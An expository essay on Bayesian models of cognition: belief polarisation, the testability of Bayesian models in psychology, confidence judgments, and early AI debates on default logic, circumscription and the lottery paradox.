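Everything so far concerns judgments at one moment. In 2019 the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued that people also change their beliefs in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Haydar's *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (2025) summarises Mandelbaum's evidence and replies to it.

In a 1983 study by Craig Anderson, people formed an opinion about whether firefighters take more or fewer risks than others, and then kept it despite contrary evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both sides reported stronger views afterwards. Daniel Batson found in 1975 that some Christians who accepted an article claiming that the New Testament was a fabrication became more confident that Jesus was the son of God. Mandelbaum explains these results by a "psychological immune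 system", which protects people's image of themselves as good, smart and competent. On this account, people keep weak beliefs because it hurts to learn that they were wrong, and become more confident in strong ones because those beliefs matter to their identity.

Bayes' rule seems at first to rule out the same evidence moving two people's beliefs in opposite directions. A belief in a hypothesis goes up if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and down if it is less probable. If two people agree about these two probabilities, their beliefs must move in the same direction, whatever their priors.

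Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that this no longer holds once a third variable enters the network. Here is an example with invented numbers. A witness says that a defendant is guilty. The network is

Guilty → Statement ← Honest

Ann and Ben agree that an honest witness tells the truth 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time. But Ann thinks the witness is honest with probability 0.8 and the defendant guilty with probability 0.6, while Ben's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The witness then says the defendant is guilty. For Ann, the probability of this statement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the defendant is guilty and 0.26 if not. For Ben, these two probabilities are reversed. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Ann's belief in guilt rises from 0.60 to 0.81 while Ben's falls from 0.40 to 0.19.

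Jern, Chang and Kemp applied Bayesian networks to several earlier studies of polarisation. In their own experiment, people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the networks predicted.

Not all polarisation can be justified with such a network, however. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and reads two studies, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. She thinks half of all studies are sound and right 80% of the time, while the rest are right half the time, by chance. She may reasonably doubt the unwelcome study more, since it conflicts with what she already believes. By Bayes' rule, after she has read both, the unwelcome study has a 65% probability of being unsound and the welcome one 45%. Yet her belief in deterrence should stay at 80%, because the two findings cancel. If she becomes more confident because the unwelcome study looks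 weak, she has counted her prior twice. To justify polarisation, she would need to think, like Ben, that some studies tend to point away from the truth.

The response of Batson's Christians is even harder to defend, because their belief grew stronger after they accepted that a hostile article was true. It is difficult to find sensible probabilities that would justify this. Had they learned only that the article existed, believers who expected attacks on the faith could have taken it as a small confirmation.

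Haydar doubts that the results are typical, or even real. In later studies of the death penalty and similar topics, people said their views had hardened, but measurements before and after showed no polarisation. Only 12 of the people who accepted Batson's article were believers. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no case in which a correction strengthened the belief it contradicted. People may also report beliefs to show which side they are on. When John Bullock and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, committed partisans gave more moderate answers.

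These findings are good reasons to reject Mandelbaum's account of how beliefs fundamentally work, but people do sometimes cling to a first opinion, as in the firefighter study. Haydar explains this by sampling. The mind has to select evidence before it applies anything like Bayes' rule, and it favours evidence that proved useful before. The evidence behind an old opinion therefore turns up too often in the sample, while new evidence may hardly turn up at all, even if the person has just said she accepts it.

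On this account, Bayes' rule describes one step but not the result. Someone whose samples favour her existing opinion will be overconfident given everything she has learned, however she then uses those samples. Haydar also concedes that researchers know little about how the mind selects evidence, so the account can easily be stretched to fit a new result. Still, it suggests an experiment. If the bias comes from familiarity, contrary evidence should gain influence as a person repeatedly meets and uses it, whereas if she is protecting her self-image, repetition should make little difference to the beliefs she cares about most.

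## Whether the claim that the mind is Bayesian can be tested

Researchers can adjust Haydar's account of why people keep old opinions to fit almost any result, a weakness that critics see throughout Bayesian psychology. Every Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood, a hypothesis space and a choice rule, the assumption that turns the posterior into a predicted response. A modeller who chooses these after seeing the data can make a good fit look like a successful prediction.

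### How much a modeller can adjust

Any single answer between 0 and 100% can be justified after the fact by choosing a suitable prior. In the breast cancer problem, for example, a positive test multiplies the odds of cancer by ten, so a doctor who then puts the probability at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) is following Bayes' rule exactly if her prior was 29% (odds of 0.4 to 1). *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a more general proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless theorists limit the priors, the likelihoods and the utilities, which measure how much a person values each outcome.

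However, two answers can conflict. Suppose a weaker test for the same disease multiplies the odds by five. With a prior of 29%, the doctor should put the probability at 67% after a positive result. If she says 80% again, no single prior fits both answers. So a Bayesian model is testable when the modeller fixes some of its parts before looking at the next result.

Jones and Love (2011) objected in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that modellers seldom constrain their models enough. Modellers generally did not base their assumptions about the environment on measurements, they argued, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. Bowers and Davis made a similar charge in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* with a series of cases, including one on the perception of speed. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers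 speed up in fog. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds. Low contrast makes the visual evidence less certain, so the prior has more influence on what people see. Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior.

In 2006 Peter Thompson and colleagues found that low contrast often makes fast movement look faster, not slower. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli answered that the model could fit such data if the prior rose again at high speeds. The original prior was still informative because it accounted for several illusions with one assumption, but the revised prior only restates the exception. This matters for Rescorla's argument that priors are real, which relies on the success of Bayesian explanations of motion illusions.

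Utilities are just as easy to adjust. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested in 2009 that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still. The explanation is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers care only about stopping the ball.

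### A game about the word "blue"

Choice rules can matter as much as priors. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman tested a Bayesian model of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Listeners saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and were told that a speaker had used the word "blue" for one of them. They then divided $100 among the objects according to how likely they thought the speaker was to mean each one.

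In the model, a word's specificity is 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. "Blue" fits two objects, so its specificity is 1/2, while "circle" fits one, so its specificity is 1. The model assumes that a speaker picks among the words that fit an object with probability proportional to their specificity. Someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third of the time. Someone who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects.

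Frank and Goodman measured the prior by asking other people which object they would want to talk about, which gave 0.2 for the blue square and 0.4 for each of the others. Bayes' rule does the rest:

blue square: 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.100

blue circle: 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133

After rescaling, the listener's belief is 43% for the square and 57% for the circle. If she splits her money in the same proportions, she bets $43 and $57, which is close to what people did.

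This calculation uses one choice rule for the speaker and another for the listener. Marcus and Davis recalculated the bets with the rule that decision theory recommends, which is to always choose the option with the highest expected value.

| How the speaker chooses a word | How the listener bets | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to belief | $43 | $57 |
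| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the likelier object | $0 | $100 |
| Always the most specific word | Either way | $100 | $0 |

The last row shows the prediction for a fully rational speaker and listener. A speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "blue" must mean the square. This prediction is the furthest from what people did.

A model can fall between the first and last rows. Suppose speakers choose words with probability proportional to specificity raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the 2012 model, in which the belief in the square is 43%. The belief rises to 56% with a power of 2 and 89% with a power of 5. How well the model predicts therefore depends on the power, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

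The result also depends on which words the listener thinks the speaker could have used. The model allows only "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", but listeners were not given this list. If the speaker might also have said "round", someone who meant the circle would say "blue" only a fifth of the time. The listener's beliefs would then be 56% for the square and 44% for the circle, making the square more likely than the circle instead of less.

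Frank's *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014) gives good reasons to think that nobody picked the rule to suit the data. The model had no numerical parameters fitted to the results, a 2009 paper had already used the same rule on a separate dataset, and direct replications gave very similar answers. Goodman and colleagues likewise defended their consistency, and Marcus and Davis accepted that defence for the work on reference games.

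Marcus and Davis did not accept it for Bayesian models in general. The model of falling towers predicts the most probable outcome, the model of everyday predictions uses the median, and the model of the squeaky balls matches probabilities. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball's path used different rules for nearly the same task, and one of them had four parameters tuned to the data. Each rule can be called optimal in some sense, but they found no principle for deciding when each applies.

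Sampling may supply such a principle. A listener who draws one sample from the posterior and names that object will choose the circle 57% of the time. If she draws 11 samples and goes with the majority, she will choose it about 68% of the time, and with 101 samples over 90%. Griffiths and colleagues cite an argument that one sample is often enough when samples take effort to draw and mistakes do little harm. If so, people should shift from proportional choice to choosing the best option as the stakes rise. Sampling explains the listener's rule better than the speaker's, though, because saying "circle" takes no more effort than saying "blue".

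### Which hypotheses a baby considers

The study of infants and squeaky balls has the same problem with its hypothesis space. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), 30 infants each watched an adult take three blue balls from a box of 16 and make them squeak, then received a yellow ball. Infants squeezed the yellow ball 2.5 times on average when 12 of the balls in the box were blue, and 0.9 times when four were.

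In the model, an infant considers whether all the balls squeak or only the blue ones do, and whether the adult is picking from the whole box or only from the balls that squeak. Together these possibilities make four hypotheses, all equally probable at first.

Suppose a quarter of the balls are blue. If all balls squeak, the probability of drawing three blue ones is 0.25³, or 1.6%, however the adult picks. If only blue balls squeak, the probability is still 1.6% when she picks from the whole box but 100% when she picks only squeaky ones, an average of 51%. The draw is about 30 times as probable if only blue balls squeak, so the infant's belief that the yellow ball squeaks falls from 50% to 3%. When three quarters of the balls are blue, the probability of the draw is 42% if all balls squeak and 71% if only blue ones do, and the belief falls only to 37%.

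Marcus and Davis point out an obvious omission. The adult can see which balls are blue but not which ones squeak, so she might just be picking blue balls. If this is as probable as each of the other two ways of picking, the infant's beliefs become 43% and 34%, instead of 37% and 3%. If picking by squeakiness is half as probable as the others, the beliefs become 46% and 40%.

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, then counted the alternatives to the published model. An infant might also wonder how the adult chose the yellow ball, or suspect other links between colour and squeaking. Four such questions, with several answers to each, give 144 combinations, of which 43 are possible and distinct hypotheses. A Bayesian model uses some set of these hypotheses. Counting only sets that combine some answers to each question in a regular way, Davis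 and Marcus still found more than 7,500 models, and saw no principled reason to prefer the published one.

Gweon and colleagues had explained that they used the simplest hypotheses needed for the evidence in all five experiments. In two of these, the adult's behaviour showed whether she was picking at random or selectively, and the infants' behaviour changed accordingly. The count of 7,500 also includes many models that make the same predictions. Adding the hypothesis that the adult was picking blue balls makes the effect smaller but does not reverse it.

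Gweon and colleagues assumed only that infants squeeze more when the evidence favours a squeak more strongly, so a difference of nine points passes their test as easily as one of 34 points. The experiments support the idea that infants consider how someone picks examples, but they provide very little evidence about whether infants entertain those four hypotheses, because the other models would have passed too.

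### What Bayesian modellers say they are claiming

Griffiths and colleagues think critics attack a claim that hardly any Bayesian makes, because the usual aim is not to show that people are optimal. A Bayesian model is a hypothesis about what problem people are solving, which researchers can test by comparing people's behaviour with the best solution. If the word game model fails, for example, listeners' beliefs about speakers may differ from those in the model. Griffiths and colleagues compare this approach to explaining bird flight by aerodynamics, which shows why wings have a certain shape without describing the muscles.

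They also distinguish a model from a framework. Experiments can refute a model of speed perception but not directly refute the Bayesian framework, just as a single observation cannot refute the germ theory of disease. A framework should survive if it keeps producing models whose new predictions prove right, and it fails if its models need constant patching. They cite as one success the prediction that information passed from person to person should drift towards what people expected beforehand. The prediction follows from treating learning and memory as Bayesian inference, whatever the subject matter, and the study of repeated predictions about films and life spans relied on it.

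Rival models are flexible too. Connectionist models, which are networks of simple units, allow many choices of layout, learning method and training examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that Bayesian assumptions only look more arbitrary because modellers have to state them. They point out that people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and that recognition time depends on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Many connectionist models include the logarithm because it fits the data, whereas in Dennis Norris's Bayesian reader model it follows from using a word's frequency as its prior probability.

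The same model shows why Bowers and Davis are not satisfied. Norris has said that the prior could also include the age at which people learn a word, which affects reading speed. Briefly flashing a word helps people recognize it faster when they see it again, and Norris and colleagues explain this by saying that the flash raises the word's prior. A flash of "talbe" also helps people read "table". The first version of the model could not explain this, so a later version represented letters differently. These are normal improvements to a theory, but a model built this way has been adjusted to fit the data as much as its rivals have.

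In their reply to Griffiths and colleagues, Bowers and Davis add that claims of optimality are common, even in the titles of papers. They agree that rival models are also flexible, and say they stressed the point only because Bayesians often describe their own models as more constrained. Their deeper objection is that a good fit is weak evidence that a model describes the right problem, since a different prior and likelihood might fit as well. The squeaky-ball study illustrates this. If the models are hypotheses about what people assume, as Griffiths and colleagues hold, models with different assumptions are the most important rivals to test.

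### Fixing the prior and dropping optimality

One remedy is to measure the parts of a model separately. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of sight and touch alone before predicting how people would combine them. Asking students how long a typical pharaoh reigned showed that they had the wrong prior. The chain of repeated predictions can also reveal a person's prior, but only if she follows Bayes' rule and answers by sampling. Researchers cannot use a prior estimated this way to test those assumptions in the same task, but they can use it to make a prediction about a different one.

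In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017), Sean Tauber and colleagues recommend separating two uses of Bayesian models. A researcher can use a model as a standard of good reasoning and test whether people meet it, or use it to describe what people believe and how they use those beliefs, without claiming that either is rational. In the pharaoh example, a researcher taking the first approach gets the prior from historical records and finds that students add too many years. A researcher taking the second infers the students' prior from their answers and finds that they expect long reigns.

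Modellers who drop the assumption of optimality no longer have to argue over whether a choice rule is rational, but they also gain more freedom, since real frequencies no longer restrict the prior. Tauber and colleagues therefore combine this approach with formal model comparison, which favours a model that makes precise predictions over one that could have fitted many results. Model comparison can only choose among models that someone has written down. To use it on the squeaky-ball study, researchers would have to write out some of the thousands of other models that Davis and Marcus counted and compare them with the published one.

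### Testing whether the mind applies the rule

Xue and Rahnev propose to test a narrower claim, which they call the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. It holds that, at the algorithmic level, the mind itself applies Bayes' rule, even if it uses a false prior or misjudges the rewards. The hypothesis is supported for a particular task if the model that best fits the data includes the rule, and the result counts against it if the model does not.

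The task must have enough variety to tell the models apart. Suppose a striped patch leans left or right, and the observer's sensory signal is a number centred on +1 for right and −1 for left, with a typical error of 1. If both directions are equally common, a Bayesian answers "right" whenever the signal is above 0, and so does someone who simply uses 0 as a threshold. If right is three times as common, the Bayesian threshold moves to −0.55. If the patch is then made fainter, so that the signals centre on +0.5 and −0.5, the threshold moves to −1.10, because the prior should count for more when the evidence is weaker. Someone who had learned to lower the threshold by a fixed amount would leave it at −0.55. Xue and Rahnev suggest combining four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, which gives 64 conditions.

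They consider confidence in perceptual decisions especially promising because researchers often ask people how likely they are to be correct, which is what Bayes' rule calculates. The main alternative is that people judge confidence directly from the strength of the sensory signal. In the example, a signal of 1 makes "right" 88% probable when the patch is clear and 73% probable when it is faint. A Bayesian who knows how clear the patch is should therefore be more confident when it is clear, while someone who relies on signal strength alone should be equally confident in both cases.

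The theories make opposite predictions about confidence in mistakes. Misleading signals are weaker on average when the patch is clear, at 0.53 compared with 0.64 when it is faint. If confidence is based on signal strength, people should therefore be less confident in mistakes about clear patches. Under Bayes' rule, average confidence in a mistake should instead rise from about 65% for faint patches to about 71% for clear ones, because the observer knows that signals are more trustworthy when the patch is clear.

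In 2024 Xue, Medha Shekhar and Rahnev reported three experiments in which people had information about how difficult each decision was. In all three, confidence followed the pattern expected if people base it on the strength of the signal. Signal-strength models also fitted better than Bayesian ones under a range of additional assumptions.

In 2022, Shannon Locke, Michael Landy and Pascal Mamassian varied uncertainty by changing the number of dots in a cloud and how widely they spread. Observers judged whether the centre of the distribution that produced the dots was to the left or right of the middle. After every two decisions, they said which one they were more confident about. Two models fitted most observers best. One used the cloud's position, spread and number of dots as cues, and the other used the distance of the signal from the threshold, adjusted for uncertainty. Neither calculated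 the probability of being correct. But observers gave the same answers to repeated pairs more often than their best models predicted, so these models were also incomplete.

In a 2020 study by Hsin-Hung Li and Wei Ji Ma, people saw three groups of coloured dots, said which group a further dot belonged to, and reported their confidence. Suppose the posterior probabilities of the three groups are 50%, 45% and 5% on one trial and 50%, 25% and 25% on another. The best answer is equally likely to be right on both, so a Bayesian should report equal confidence. Li and Ma found that people's confidence depended instead on the gap between the two most probable groups, which is 5 points on the first trial and 25 on the second. This contradicts the theory that confidence is the probability of being correct, but it does not show that people avoid Bayes' rule, because the model that fitted best calculates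 the posteriors before comparing them.

Xue and Rahnev call the evidence against explicit Bayes in confidence judgments preliminary. The evidence also does not show how people make the decision itself. People might weigh signals by Bayes' rule when judging the patch and then use a shortcut to report how sure they are.

### Realists and instrumentalists

Philosophers disagree about what a successful Bayesian model would show. A realist takes its success as a reason to believe that the mind really has the priors and posteriors it describes. An instrumentalist treats the model as a tool for predicting and organising behaviour. Rescorla is a realist, particularly about perception, but could accept Xue and Rahnev's results on confidence without giving up the priors. On Rescorla's broader reading, a brain can hold degrees of belief by sampling.

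Matteo Colombo, Lee Elkin and Stephan Hartmann reject the inference from the success of Bayesian models to their truth in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*. They argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, and that it is debatable whether the evidence supports it better. They recommend staying agnostic about whether the models are true. Madhur Mangalam is harsher in *The Myth of the Bayesian Brain* (2025), arguing that the framework has become too flexible to refute and that success in describing behaviour is no evidence of Bayesian computation in the brain.

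In *Critique of Pure Bayesian Cognitive Science*, Vincenzo Crupi and Fabrizio Calzavarini (2023) trace much of the trouble to rational analysis, the method of working out the best solution to a problem and using it to explain what people do. They think a modified Bayesian programme could still work. The goalkeeper example shows why the method needs modifying. If researchers respond to every failed prediction by redescribing what people want or believe, they never test the assumption that people solve the problem well.

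Realism is more plausible when a prior also predicts data other than those that suggested it. If the preference for slow speeds is a real state of the visual system, a prior estimated from how fast a person sees patterns drift should also predict that person's errors in another task, such as catching a faint moving target. An instrumentalist can use the same prior in both tasks but has no reason to expect it to work. Critics who think that modellers can make any prior fit would also struggle to explain such transfer, provided that the researchers fixed the prior before collecting the second set of data.

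## Rules with exceptions and conclusions held as true

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks in which people estimate, bet or report how sure they are, but much everyday reasoning involves none of these. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies and puts a lid on the cage. If she then learns that Tweety is a penguin, she gives up the conclusion. She is not aware of using a number at either point. She treats "birds fly" as a default rule, which holds unless she knows of an exception. Some of the founders of AI inferred that common sense does not depend on probabilities, and they developed logics for drawing and withdrawing conclusions without them.

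### Rules that nobody can state in full

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more premises. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, it also follows that Tweety does not fly, but the first conclusion still holds. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call reasoning that lacks it non-monotonic.

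Listing the exceptions avoids the contradiction but makes the rule hard to apply. If the rule is "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings", nobody can conclude that Tweety flies without first ruling out every exception, and the list could be extended indefinitely. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of a rowboat, which can take someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if they are unbroken, if they fit each other, and so on.

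John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969. Someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will normally reach the friend at home, but the page may be missing from the phone book, the number may be new, or the phone system may be out of order. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every statement and raised two objections. People do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers, and it is unclear how to give a statement about "every" or "some" a probability that matches how firmly people believe it. They accepted that a reasoning program would eventually need to make statements about the probabilities of events, but not that all its knowledge should come with numbers. They tentatively suggested that a program could move from "normally Q" to "probably Q" whenever Q was consistent with the rest of its knowledge.

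### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed a precise logic of this kind. A default rule has three parts: a prerequisite, which must be among the conclusions already reached, a justification, which must be consistent with them, and a consequent, which the reasoner may then add. In the rule about birds, the justification and the consequent are the same:

If x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that x flies.

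Suppose that the known facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies.

1. The reasoner works out everything that follows from the facts by classical logic. Nothing follows about whether Tweety flies.
2. The prerequisite holds, because Tweety is a bird.
3. The justification holds too, because nothing implies that Tweety does not fly.
4. The reasoner adds "Tweety flies" and whatever follows from it, including that Tweety is not a penguin.

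Now she learns that Tweety is a penguin and starts again from the larger set of facts. "Tweety does not fly" already follows by classical logic, so the default's justification fails and the default adds nothing. In Reiter's view, default conclusions are best seen as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

Defaults can conflict. Poole (1985) gives the example of an emu called Edna and two defaults, that birds fly and that emus do not. If the reasoner applies the first, she concludes that Edna flies, which blocks the second. If she starts with the second, she concludes the reverse. Each conclusion is consistent on its own, and the two rules do not determine which is right. People easily conclude that Edna does not fly, because the rule about emus is more specific. Poole's system therefore compares the competing conclusions and prefers the one based on more specific knowledge.

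A default's justification is also hard to check. McCarthy and Hayes noted that no program can always determine whether a statement in a rich logical language is consistent with others. A reasoner who uses a default doesn't have to list the exceptions, but she still has to make sure that none of them follows from what she knows.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's method, circumscription, keeps the language of classical logic and assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. The rule about birds becomes "a bird that is not abnormal flies". If all we know is that Tweety is a bird, the rule allows three situations. Tweety may be normal and fly, be abnormal and fly anyway, or be abnormal and not fly. Circumscription keeps only the situations with no unnecessary abnormality. This leaves only the first, so we conclude that Tweety flies.

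Suppose we add that penguins are abnormal birds and that Tweety is a penguin. The first situation is no longer possible, and the other two are equally abnormal, so we cannot conclude either that Tweety flies or that it does not. To conclude that it does not, we need another rule, that a penguin flies only if it is abnormal even for a penguin. A flightless penguin now has one abnormality and a flying penguin has two, so we conclude that Tweety does not fly. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) gives each kind of abnormality its own label, so that a bird that cannot fly may still have feathers like any other.

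Someone must also decide what the method may change while it minimises abnormality. In McCarthy's full set of rules, objects in general do not fly, so every bird is abnormal in one respect. If the method can change which things count as birds, penguins, ostriches or canaries, it removes the abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. It gives the expected answers again once the facts include a particular canary and a particular ostrich. McCarthy proposed a separate list of what may vary, but admitted that this was not quite satisfactory. He also hoped the method would help with the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged.

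Some default rules are conventions or policies rather than claims about what usually happens. McCarthy says that a customer who orders a birdcage need not pay if the builder leaves off the top, even though she never said that her bird could fly. By convention, people mention that a bird can't fly when it matters, and this convention would hold even if most pet birds were flightless. "The meeting is on Wednesday unless we decide otherwise" is likewise a policy rather than an estimate of how likely the meeting is. These examples don't settle whether "birds fly" expresses a probability.

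### Cheeseman's defence of probability

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that AI needed none of the new formalisms. He held that the standard default should be "most birds fly", a piece of evidence to combine with everything else known about a particular bird.

Probabilities certainly allow a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. Suppose that of 1,000 birds, 20 are penguins, none of which fly, and 950 of the other 980 do. Then

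P(flies | bird) = 950/1,000 = 0.95

P(flies | bird and penguin) = 0/20 = 0

When the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin, they switch from the probability that a bird flies to the probability that a penguin flies. Both statements remain true, so there is no contradiction to repair. Belief can also rise and then fall. In Peharz's example, Tim probably cannot fly, probably can once we learn that Tim is a bird, and probably cannot if we then learn that the bird is sick. Non-monotonic reasoning is therefore not evidence against probability.

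The missing numbers are a harder problem. Cheeseman thinks the objection confuses probabilities with frequencies. A doctor who needed a frequency would have to find many earlier patients with the same combination of symptoms, and often there are none. Cheeseman treats a probability as a degree of belief, which doesn't require such a record. When information is missing, he recommends spreading belief as evenly as the known facts allow. For example, the probability of a six is 1/6 for a fair die, and also for a loaded one if we don't know which number it favours, but we expect to revise the figure for the loaded die after seeing some throws.

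Spreading belief evenly works for dice because the six possibilities are given. In other cases the reasoner has to choose what to spread belief over. Cheeseman's own example is a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. Spreading belief evenly by area gives a different answer from spreading it evenly by latitude, and only knowledge of how the ship got there can determine which is right.

McCarthy's most persuasive argument concerns cases where nobody has listed the possibilities. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests crossing by a bridge upstream. When told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. People settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges or sea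 monsters, let alone judge them improbable. A Bayesian model needs a hypothesis space, and the puzzle shows that people choose one by means other than probability. They could still reason with probabilities within that space, so the argument shows only that probability is not enough.

### Too many combinations

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that a finite mind could not, in general, reason with probabilities. Suppose ten facts might affect whether Tweety flies, such as being a penguin, being sick or having clipped wings. These facts can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and a reasoner prepared for all of them needs a probability for each. For this one conclusion, 20 facts would require more than a million probabilities and 30 would require more than a billion. Harman held that people mostly believe things outright, and that one belief is stronger than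 another only in the sense that it would be harder to give up.

Pearl's networks address part of this argument. If the ten facts are independent of each other given whether Tweety flies, the reasoner needs only 21 numbers, one prior, plus two likelihoods for each fact. But this works only if the independence is real, and the reasoner still has to update the probabilities, which can be very slow when the network is densely connected.

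Another reply is that people do hold plain beliefs, propositions they treat as true for practical purposes without assigning them a probability, but that these beliefs serve to simplify probabilistic reasoning. If the reasoner takes seven of the ten facts as settled, only eight combinations of the other three remain. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder defended a view of this kind in 2014, on which believing something means being disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning unless something prompts one to reconsider.

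Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, describes John, who goes to the cupboard for cereal, finds it empty and realises that Mary must have finished the box at breakfast. He walked over without hesitation because being wrong would waste only a few steps. With more at stake, he might have remembered Mary's breakfast and estimated the chance that any cereal was left. Pearl thinks this explains why management science, which deals with a wide range of gains and losses, adopted probabilities more readily than AI did. He also cites the economist John Harsanyi and the computer scientist Ronald Loui for the point that definite beliefs are easier to store, communicate and match against rules for action.

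On this view, people need some way to return to probabilities when the stakes rise. Julia Staffel pointed out in 2019 that doing this exactly would take the kind of complicated calculation that plain beliefs are supposed to spare them. People who simplify in this way can therefore end up with beliefs that do not fit together. This matters little in John's kitchen, but a mind with plain beliefs will not always reach the Bayesian answer, even if those beliefs approximate it.

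### The lottery paradox

If plain beliefs stand in for probabilities, there should be a rule for when a probability is high enough to justify belief. Cheeseman suggests treating a proposition as certain when its probability is close enough to 1 to be beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner.

Suppose a reasoner believes any claim whose probability is above a certain threshold. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, which is above the threshold, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she may combine her beliefs, she must believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, but she knows that one of them will win. The philosopher Henry Kyburg devised this paradox in 1961.

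The problem arises well before the last ticket. The probability that the first nine tickets all lose is 0.991, which is above the threshold, but for the first ten it is 0.990, which is not. A higher threshold does not remove the paradox. With a threshold of 0.9999, she no longer believes that any particular ticket will lose, but the paradox returns in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

Kyburg's solution was to let people believe each of two statements without believing that both are true. This is consistent with probability theory, but it makes plain beliefs much less useful, since people combine them all the time when they plan a day or follow an argument.

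The logics of default reasoning avoid the contradiction in other ways. With a default that each ticket loses, Reiter's logic produces 1,000 alternative sets of conclusions, each with a different winner. Circumscription implies that exactly one ticket is abnormal but not which one, so it does not imply that any particular ticket loses.

In the 1987 paper, Pearl proposed accepting the single most probable complete account of the evidence, without using a threshold. Every account of the lottery includes one winner, so the accepted account can never imply that every ticket loses. When all the tickets have the same chance, the rule selects nothing. But if one person holds two tickets and everyone else holds one, it selects her as the winner, although her chance is only 0.2%. Pearl admits he would not bet $1,000 on her.

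He also describes a patient whose test shows an 80% chance that he is healthy. Under the rule, the patient should believe he is healthy. The patient then imagines ten equally probable ways his healthy life might go, such as a trip to the Bahamas. Each has a probability of 8%, while the disease has 20%, so the most probable account is now that he is ill, though his daydreams should make no difference. Pearl's remedy is to include only the distinctions that matter for the decision at hand, so the rule works only after someone has sensibly chosen what to consider. McCarthy's river puzzle raised the same difficulty.

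### Plain beliefs as extreme probabilities

In 1996, Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl developed a proposal that gives plain beliefs probabilities infinitesimally close to 1. An infinitesimal is a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. McCarthy had already read defaults this way, taking the probability that a bird cannot fly as infinitesimal. In the 1997 encyclopedia entry, Pearl explains that a reasoner can combine plain beliefs defined this way and use them in deductions, as in logic, but can also retract them, as in probability theory.

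An ordinary probability of exactly 1 would not do. If every bird flew with probability 1 and penguins never flew, the probability that a bird was a penguin would be exactly 0, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. An infinitesimal leaves room for the surprise. Let ε stand for an infinitesimal. If penguins are surprising among birds and flying penguins are surprising among penguins, the probabilities for a bird are roughly these:

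| Kind of bird | Probability | Degree of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Not a penguin, flies | close to 1 | 0 |
| Not a penguin, does not fly | about ε | 1 |
| Penguin, does not fly | about ε | 1 |
| Penguin, flies | about ε² | 2 |

The total for birds that fly is infinitesimally close to 1, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird believes that it flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, only the last two rows remain. Their sum is about ε, and dividing each row by it makes "does not fly" close to 1 and "flies" about ε. Ordinary conditioning has led her to believe that Tweety does not fly. She doesn't need the value of ε, only the degrees of surprise, which are small whole numbers. This answers much of McCarthy and Hayes's complaint that the numbers are unavailable.

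The approach also settles Poole's case of Edna. Given "emus don't fly", if emus were not surprising among birds, flightless birds would not be surprising either, and "birds fly" would be false. So the two defaults together imply that emus are rare among birds, and the more specific rule takes precedence without any added preference.

In the lottery, each ticket has a 1/1,000 chance of winning, which is small but not infinitesimal. The reasoner therefore has no plain belief that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox does not arise. Combining plain beliefs is safe because a finite number of infinitesimal risks adds up to an infinitesimal risk.

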